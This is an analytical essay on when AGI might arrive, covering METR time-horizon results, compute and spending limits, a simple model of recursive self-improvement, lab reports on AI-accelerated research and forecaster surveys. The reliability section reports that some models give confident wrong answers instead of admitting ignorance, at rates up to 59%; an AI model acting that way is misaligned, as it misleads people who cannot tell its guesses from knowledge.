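Software can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train models on such problems by rewarding right answers millions of times. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, because its value may not be clear for years. Sceptics therefore expect AI to become superhuman at checkable work while improving slowly at everything else. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives them some support. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, but those were mostly about programming and mathematics.

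METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs. In its earlier studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. A program can pass every check and still be too poorly organised for anyone else to use.

The November update included tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to use, and staff found none of them good enough. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was not surprised and welcomed the move towards open-ended evaluation. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year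 earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar".

Models have also fallen short in trials on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

OpenAI has released figures on its own researchers' use of agents. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later it published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026). According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed without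 help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models. The two announcements are compatible, because a system can manage some tasks that take days while failing at many that take hours. But if the success rate is 46% at two to four hours, the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's real work is probably no more than about four hours, around a tenth of METR's figure.

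The gap is wider at higher success rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated 80% time horizons from data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Faisal reports his results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

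Some of this gap may have little to do with ability, because some real requests are impossible. For example, the data may not exist, or the agent may lack permission to use it. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is well ahead of both companies.

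Taken at face value, Naam's figures delay the forecast but still allow it to come true within the decade. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes has to double about 9.3 times to reach a month. That would happen in 2029 if it doubles every 3.6 months, in 2032 if it doubles every seven, and after 2036 only if doubling takes longer than about 13 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict. If he is right, nobody can use METR's doubling time to predict progress on real work. But four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, and researchers tend to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

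Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He gives several examples of fast improvement where answers are hard to check:

- On a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models' scores have moved steadily closer to experts'. At the pace since 2023 they would match the experts in the first half of 2028.
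- On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026. By November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.
- Models have become better at designing efficient AI experiments, and their improvement sped up around the start of 2026.

Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such work, because the work can still be checked, though more slowly, and because skills learned on checkable problems carry over. His examples show that the improvement isn't confined to mathematics and programming. But they are themselves tests that somebody found a way to score, and agreeing with experts about an argument is easier than coming up with a good one. A 16% success rate also leaves most of the legal work undone. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that judgement isn't improving, but too recent to show how fast it is improving on the job. That speed is probably the most important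 unknown for AGI by 2036, since a two-year lag would hardly affect the claim, while a fifteen-year lag would make it wrong.

### Reliability and guessing

Most employers wouldn't accept a 50% success rate from an employee. If the curve for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has the same shape as the invented agent's, its 80% horizon is ten hours and its 99% horizon is about 24 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take far more tasks than it has, and a few faulty tasks would ruin the result.

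Retrying has limited benefit for GPT-5 because it fails some tasks every time. On tasks close to its horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore raise its success rate from about a half to about two-thirds, and only if someone could tell which attempts had worked. If the attempts had instead been independent, each with a 50% chance of success, five would have produced at least one success 97% of the time.

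Still, METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. If that is right, requiring higher reliability only delays when agents can handle tasks of a given length. On the invented agent's curve, the 99% horizon reaches any given length 6.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or about two years later at the recent pace and four at the older one. The 99% horizon would reach one month between mid-2029 and the end of 2031. A 99% success rate would still be far too low for some jobs, but people in those jobs also make mistakes, and organisations have ways of catching them.

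Some models also guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the company reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a model with that rate that answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly would have given about 18 wrong answers and admitted ignorance on about 12 questions.

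Guessing does harm in work where nobody checks the result, because the person relying on the model can't tell which answers are guesses. But it doesn't seem to be built into the technology. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the guessing rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon then led Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, so a model can be among the most capable without guessing much.

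### Learning on the job

Unlike people, models have fixed weights and mostly don't keep learning at work. METR's measurements capture almost none of this difference because the people it times are new to each project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and someone who knew the project well would often finish sooner. So a model with a one-month horizon would match a capable newcomer brought in for a month. That falls well short of replacing a colleague who has worked with the same customers and code for five years.

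Keeping notes partly makes up for this. Developers also release new models every few months, and each can learn from more recent data. But this general training wouldn't normally teach a model how a particular firm works, and many firms would refuse to share the records it would need to learn this.

Todd expects researchers to find more efficient ways for models to learn, possibly within a year, partly because AI can help with the search. He reasons that new learning methods are easy to test, and AI is already good at problems whose solutions are easy to check. But testing may take longer than he suggests. To find out whether a model keeps improving for a year on the job without forgetting its earlier skills, someone may have to run it for a year.

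### Whether AGI needs a new method

Several leading researchers think that continual learning and related abilities need a method nobody has found yet. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has the worst record of specific predictions among them. In 2022 he said that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but GPT-4 could explain this a year later.

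LeCun also argued in 2023 that language models were doomed because their errors compound. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per step, a model would complete a thousand-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Agents now run their own programs, notice when something has failed and fix it, and they could hardly finish week-long tasks otherwise.

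His broader position doesn't depend on either prediction. He thinks predicting text is the wrong foundation, and that human-level AI needs "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. He left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to build them. His argument fits AI's remaining gaps in robotic skills better than it fits AI's record on desk work.

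Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), objects that language models learn from what people have written. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he called them a dead end because they have no real goals and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions while in use. His objection about learning from human writing is weaker now, because developers train models by trial and reward on a huge scale, and the October proofs were not in any text the models could have copied. But the models' weights still don't change during use, which is Sutton's main concern.

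Ilya Sutskever, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end. Developers have since got more of their gains from post-training, as he expected, but they still pretrain new frontier models. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise far worse than people, who can learn to drive from a few hours of practice, and that fixing this would take new research. He still expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years, and the early part of that range falls within the decade.

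Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away, which would put it around 2035, and that coding agents had been of little use on his latest project. By January 2026 he was writing that agents produced about 80% of his code. His complaint about agents was out of date within three months, but his ten-year estimate may still be right.

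A researcher can believe that today's methods are insufficient and still expect AGI by 2036. The likelihood depends on how many new methods AGI needs and how often researchers find them. Suppose, for illustration, that breakthroughs as important as the reasoning models of 2024 arrive at random, on average once every five years. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is 86%. If AGI needs two, the chance falls to 59%, and if it needs three, to 32%. Khoja and Hiscott think one would be enough. LeCun's programme, which replaces the foundations of today's methods, probably needs several.

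## Whether progress will slow down or speed itself up

How soon researchers find new methods depends partly on how many people are looking and how much compute they have for experiments. Both have grown extremely fast for several years. Some forecasters expect this growth to slow sharply around 2030, because nobody will be able to afford to continue it. Others expect recursive self-improvement by then, with AI doing the research that produces better AI. People who take both possibilities seriously often conclude that AGI will come either by the early 2030s or much later.

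### What has driven progress

Developers get more compute by spending more and by getting more computing for each dollar. They also need researchers to find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. The figures for money, chips and compute in this table come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The estimate of staff growth comes from Heninger's *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025).

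| What grows | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times |
| Computing per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.3 times |
| World stock of AI compute | 3 times |
| OpenAI's compute | 4 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3.2 times |
| Staff at Anthropic | 2.4 times |
| Staff at OpenAI | 2 times |
| Staff at Google DeepMind | 1.4 times |

Spending 70% more on chips that are 30% better value buys 2.2 times as much computing. Purchases have grown faster. The world installed 2.7 times as much new AI compute in 2025 as in 2024, perhaps because a growing share of the money went on AI chips. OpenAI outpaced the industry, as its data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and newer chips also do more computing per watt.

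The figure for algorithms means developers need about a tenth as much compute to reach a given level of performance as they did two years earlier. It dates from early 2025 and is less certain than the figures for compute, because people can count chips but have to infer efficiency from test results. A developer with four times as much compute as last year, and algorithms that use it 3.2 times as efficiently, can achieve as much as one with about 13 times the compute and last year's algorithms. Researchers call this combined quantity "effective compute".

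The staff figures are also rough, because they come from press reports and count many employees who do no research. They imply that staff numbers grow 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic.

### Why spending can't keep multiplying

Heninger also extrapolated the capital that AI companies had raised, which was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year at OpenAI, 3.3 at xAI and 3.5 at Anthropic. On those trends, the three would have raised about $780 billion by July 2027, more than 60% of all the venture capital under management in the United States. By July 2033 they would have raised more than $860 trillion, but all the wealth in the world is only about $500 trillion. Heninger admits the extrapolation is reckless, but it shows that the trend has to break before 2033 unless AI itself generates most of the money.

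Epoch AI expects the strain to come sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for now they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

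To keep quadrupling computing power every year at that point, with chips improving by 30% a year, the world would have to triple its spending annually. Epoch AI thinks AI capital expenditure could be about $1 trillion in 2027. Tripling it each year would bring it to $27 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that growth on this scale is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

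Progress wouldn't stop if spending levelled off. Companies would still add a trillion dollars' worth of chips each year, those chips would keep getting better, and researchers could go on training new models with whatever compute they had. The question is how much slower growth would be. In one estimate, the compute available for the largest training systems grows about 3.5 times a year from 2022 to 2028 and about 1.55 times a year from then until 2045. The lower rate comes from investment growing by 10% a year and computing per dollar by 40% (1.1 × 1.4 ≈ 1.55). The time needed for a thousandfold increase is

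years = ln(1,000) / ln(growth per year)

which gives about 5.5 years at the higher rate and about 16 at the lower one. For comparison, GPT-4 used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, so a thousandfold increase is more than one and a half steps of that size.

The lower rate assumes that training models on automatically checked problems fails to work at scale and that nothing else transforms AI before 2045. The forecaster who proposed it didn't particularly expect that outcome, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make the assumption about training very hard to defend. He also expected a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base, so 1.55 is an average over a period of uneven growth. It is still a reasonable guide to what would happen if AI's earnings disappointed investors. So far they haven't disappointed everywhere. Anthropic's annualised revenue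 rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, though Epoch AI doubts it can keep up that pace.

### Power, chips and data

Even with unlimited money, companies would need enough electricity to run their chips. OpenAI has forecast internally that its data centres will have a capacity in the "low double digits" of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, it is more than six times the company's 2025 capacity and about the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. According to one calculation from early 2025, AI chips would use more than 4% of American electricity by 2028 even if annual chip sales stayed constant. Ten times as many chips would use 40%. The United States could build the power plants, but probably not within the two or three years that the current growth rate allows.

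TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all leading AI chips. In early 2025 it could have made about five times as many by diverting capacity from phones and other products, but making fifty times as many would have required enormous new construction. New installations are growing 2.7-fold a year, which would use up a fivefold margin in less than two years, or somewhat longer if each chip does more. Supply is already tight, and the hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply, though developers could keep using the chips they already had.

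Data looks like a weaker limit on progress than it did a few years ago. The supply of human-written text for pretraining is finite, but it is probably large enough for the training runs that companies plan for 2028. Developers can also have models produce their own training data. For example, a model might attempt 100,000 math problems. Software discards the wrong answers, and the next model trains on the reasoning that led to the right ones. That model can then solve harder problems, and its solutions can be used to train its successor. This works best where software can check the answers, so a shortage of data could still slow progress on the kinds of work AI is already worst at.

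Hiring is a softer limit. Heninger calculates that if recent trends continued until July 2033, OpenAI would have 1.8 million employees and Anthropic 2.4 million. Walmart has 2.1 million, so this isn't impossible. But each discovery tends to make the next harder to find, so the field needs more and more researchers to keep progress steady, and the number of people with the necessary talent is limited.

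### How a slowdown changes the forecast

Suppose someone has no idea how much compute AGI needs, and gives each tenfold increase a 15% chance of being enough. If compute grows 3.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 1.8 years, and the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 8.5%. If compute grows 1.55 times a year, a tenfold increase takes more than five years, and the annual chance falls to 3%.

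| When fast growth ends | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 35% |
| End of 2030 | 42% |
| Not before 2037 | 59% |

The 15% is invented, but other values give a similar pattern. AGI is much more likely to arrive in the years when compute is growing fast, and if those years pass without it, the wait could be long. Forecasters who reason like this put the most likely year around 2030 and the median date many years later, as the invented forecaster in the first section does.

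The example leaves out algorithms. The slowdown would be much milder if they kept improving at the recent rate. With compute growing only 1.55 times a year, effective compute would then grow about five times a year instead of 11, and a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years instead of just under three. However, researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, so a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too. If algorithms improved by only 50% a year, the thousandfold increase would take about eight years.

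### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Everything so far assumes that people do the research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in 2025, predicted that within two to ten years AI would begin recursively improving itself, making calculations like these obsolete.

A simple model shows what such a loop requires. Suppose that AI does all of the research into better AI software, on a fixed number of chips. Whether progress then speeds up depends on a number, r, that measures how much the software improves as research accumulates:

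software quality = (total research effort so far)^r

Quality here means how much useful work the software gets out of the same chips. When it doubles, AI can do twice as much research each month. The time each doubling takes follows in four steps:

1. To double the quality of the software, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
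3. The software is now twice as good, so AI gets through research twice as fast.
4. The doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

With r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last but takes only 0.89 times as long, so progress keeps accelerating. With r = 0.7, each needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. Small differences in r add up to very large ones in time. If the first doubling takes six months:

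| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5 years | 27 years |

Taken literally, r = 1.2 implies that the software becomes infinitely good after about four and a half years, which is impossible. At some point the useful discoveries must run out and r must fall. The model gives no way to estimate how many doublings will happen before then.

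### Whether experiments need more chips

Estimates of r for various kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. The growth rates given earlier show why r is hard to estimate. When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, r is the logarithm of the growth in quality divided by the logarithm of the growth in effort. Algorithms have improved about 3.2-fold a year while OpenAI's staff has doubled annually, so if staff is all that matters, r is ln(3.2) / ln(2), or about 1.7. But OpenAI's compute was quadrupling over the same period, and the extra experiments this allowed may account for some of the improvement in algorithms.

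This matters a great deal, because a self-improving AI can copy itself but can't copy its chips. Here is the same calculation under three assumptions about what research effort consists of, with the number of chips fixed once AI takes over:

| What counts as research effort | Estimated r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1.7 | 0.76 |
| Researchers and compute, weighted equally | 1.1 | 1.3 |
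| Compute only | 0.84 | 2.3 |

The same history is therefore consistent with both explosive acceleration and a marked slowdown. With equal weights, doubling software quality speeds up research only by a factor of the square root of two, because half of the input hasn't changed. That is why progress slows even though r is above 1. These are rough figures from one company's staff and a field-wide estimate of efficiency, but better data wouldn't remove the problem. Staff and compute have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate using past data.

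People who expect acceleration reply that AI systems doing research could make much better use of the same chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, catch bugs before a costly training run begins, and stop unpromising experiments early. This is plausible, since human researchers waste compute. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers can only find out which by running the large experiments.

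Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different doubt, about whether more research leads to more new ideas. They observe that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years without an obvious matching increase in progress, and that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, which became the foundation of modern AI. Millions of copies of one model might crowd around the same ideas even more. AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen, but sees no reason to expect a fixed speed limit near the human level. It gives the example of driving, which took AI developers more than two decades, while some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. If AI learned that efficiently, many experiments would need far less data and time.

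Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's role in research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. AI Futures Project agrees, and its model shows progress becoming very steep without any sudden jumps. The absence of a dramatic moment in 2026 is therefore not evidence against the loop. More useful evidence would be whether AI has begun to speed up progress and whether the speed-up is growing.

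### What Google DeepMind reports

Experts disagree about what AI's growing role in research means. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who see it as a sign that full automation is coming and others who see it as a mundane extension of the software researchers already use. Test scores can't settle the disagreement because benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI is automating in practice, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). That paper proposes measuring the automation and its effects directly. The closest thing to such measurements comes from the AI companies.

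Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

Automation of coding was moving very fast. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. AI can write nearly all the code for a program and still need an engineer to correct it several times.

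Even if AI wrote all of the code unaided, research might not go much faster. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher gets only 1.8 times as much done. Even instantaneous coding would only double the researcher's output, because the other half of the time goes to deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and making sense of the results. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90% of the whole job.

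On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International describes the term as covering AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so his statement may be consistent with the October report, though it sounds like a reversal. AI could help greatly with all of those tasks without significantly accelerating progress overall, particularly if each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, since the lab released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

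Both statements came from people with something to gain. A lab that reported rapid self-improvement would face pressure to strengthen its safeguards, and a chief executive benefits from seeming to lead the field. The October report deserves more weight because it is a detailed assessment with measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave an impression. The forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Argon had reached neither of the lab's official thresholds for AI research, one for automation and one for acceleration. It estimated a chance of about 31% that the lab would report a model crossing either threshold by the end of 2027.

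### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic described much larger effects in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had averaged between 2021 and 2025, and that its model Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results, AI systems had gone from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months. But Anthropic acknowledged that no system could yet design and develop its own successor, and called full self-improvement "not inevitable".

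The eightfold figure is weak evidence of faster research, because AI tends to write more code for the same job and companies can produce code they never use. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software the firms released.

Anthropic's employees seem to be running into a similar limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The paper identifies human attention as the bottleneck. The company could remove it by letting agents check each other, but only if it trusted them to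 notice the mistakes that matter.

The best outside evidence comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. It examined performance data, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's central estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, is the one given in the previous section. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises what lies behind it:

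- Depending on which benchmarks the team used and how, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.
- When the team included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.
- The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.
- It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.
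- It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

At 80% of the central estimate, AI help had raised the pace of progress by about four-fifths, and at 80% of the 1.4 estimate, by about a third. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

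OpenAI's announcement of an automated research intern, and its figures on how often agents finish research tasks without help, show what AI can do for the company's researchers, but not how much faster its models are improving as a result. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours could save a lot of time or very little, depending on how long people spend finding and fixing its failures on the other 54%.

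Anthropic's results and Google DeepMind's could both be accurate. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or METR may have measured the kinds of task that improved fastest. A single speed-up doesn't demonstrate a feedback loop. If AI help makes research 1.8 times as fast and stays at that figure, progress is faster but doesn't accelerate further. In the model above, acceleration would appear as a figure that kept rising from one generation of AI to the next without more chips. One estimate from one autumn isn't enough to show that, and compute is growing so quickly that its effect would be hard to separate from that of AI help.

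### How much acceleration would offset a slowdown

AGI by 2036 doesn't require an explosive loop. It may be enough for AI to make up for slower growth in compute. If compute grew 1.55 times a year instead of 3.5, algorithms would have to improve about 70% faster than they have been to keep effective compute growing at its recent rate. Researchers would need to make a year's worth of progress in about seven months, with less growth in compute for their experiments.

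METR's range for Anthropic extends well below and well above that level, and the comparison is inexact because METR measured performance on tasks rather than the efficiency of algorithms. If the central estimate is right and applies to other leading developers, AI is already helping enough to offset most or all of a slowdown in compute. If Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration is more typical, a slowdown around 2030 would probably delay AGI by years, unless AI became much better at research first. On Epoch AI's figures, developers can keep expanding faster than the chip industry for roughly three to five more years. That is enough time for several more generations of models, and if recent trends continue, each will do more of the research than the one before.

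## What forecasters and AI researchers expect

People who follow AI closely disagree about how much of this acceleration is real and how far it will go, and their predicted dates for AGI differ by decades. Researchers in large surveys give the latest dates, users of forecasting websites give earlier ones, and the earliest come mostly from people who work at the leading companies or study them full-time.

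### Surveys of researchers

The best-known surveys belong to a series that began with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For that paper, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI, because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

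In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the same milestone. Taken together, the researchers estimated a 10% chance of reaching it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that nothing disrupted scientific progress. The 50% date had been 2060 in the previous year's survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

Before that, researchers' predicted dates had not moved steadily in either direction. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1972 poll in which most of the audience at a London lecture series expected human-level AI to take at least 50 years. Four decades later, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found a median date of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the date was 2060. Among researchers who had also answered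 in 2016, it moved from 2062 to 2076, though there were too few of them for the change to mean much.

| Survey | Date for human-level AI | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2022 or later, for most | 50 or more |
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | About 27 to 38 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) reports that researchers asked in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. That is 69 years later than the date they gave when asked about tasks instead of jobs. The two dates should be about the same, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that did every task better than people could do every job too. At least one of the dates must be a poor guide to what researchers believe, and perhaps few of them had a settled belief before they were asked.

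For a rough chance by 2036, one can draw a straight line between the survey's two points:

10% + (9 years / 20 years) × 40% = 28%

This estimate is crude. If the chance each year is constant from 2027 to 2047, the result is 31%. The estimate also includes the 10% chance for the period through 2027, which is nearly over. If machines still fall short at the end of 2027, the line leaves 18 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or a 20% chance. The question about occupations implies a chance below 10%, since its 10% date was 2037. All respondents answered before the first reasoning models came out.

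*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers, which would make the surveys too optimistic. Its most serious criticism is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check whose probabilities to trust.

The researchers' association AAAI published another survey in March 2025. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of the survey's 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method and gave no date, so the result doesn't show when respondents expected AGI. Someone who expects a new method to produce it in 2030 could have given the same answer as someone who expects that in 2090.

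The Forecasting Research Institute has the most recent large panel of experts. Its results from spring 2026 imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and therefore a little less by 2036. The strict definition explains some of this caution. But the experts also disagree about much narrower questions. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems) by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. AI solved one in September 2026. The panel's AGI forecasts predate that result and METR's report on Anthropic, so they may be out of date.

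### Which Metaculus date is which

Some articles put the Metaculus forecast for AGI at about 2028, and others at about 2033. The later date is the forecast from late 2025 and early 2026 for the question about "general" AI, which includes a robotics test. The earlier date fits the easier "weakly general" question, whose median has been in late 2027 for more than a year. The 2020 and 2023 readings below come from The Decoder, and the two with exact dates come from Longterm Wiki's copies of the Metaculus page.

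| Question | When read | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" | Early 2020 | About 2051 |
| "Weakly general" | 2023 | January 2026 |
| "Weakly general" | October 2025 | October 2027 |
| "Weakly general" | Second half of 2026 | September 2027 |
| "General" | October 2025 | June 2033 |
| "General" | 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| "General" | 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| "General" | Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

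The middle half of the Metaculus forecast for the "general" question runs from March 2028 to October 2036, so these forecasters give roughly a 75% chance that an AI will pass all the tests, including robotics, within the decade. That is several times the chance implied by the Institute's experts.

The site's forecasts don't fit together well, though. In a third question, forecasters expect superintelligence 28 months after the first weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a "general" AI, even though any superintelligence should easily qualify as one. Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for the "general" question. Still, forecasters who had thought hard about the whole sequence would probably not have produced these numbers.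 Metaculus scores people on accuracy, but that is a weak incentive when the score may be many years away.

### The *AI 2027* forecasters change course twice

Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, and the group's forecasts moved later again at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI in the years before full automation.

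Forecasts then began to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", the equivalent milestone for research staff, would arrive before 2029. In October, Voss still reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his AGI forecast back to 2034.

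The largest shift in forecasts came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Such an AI would meet almost any definition of AGI.

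METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI help was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They therefore tried several other ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

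- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending what staff reported about how much AI helped them gave mid-2028.
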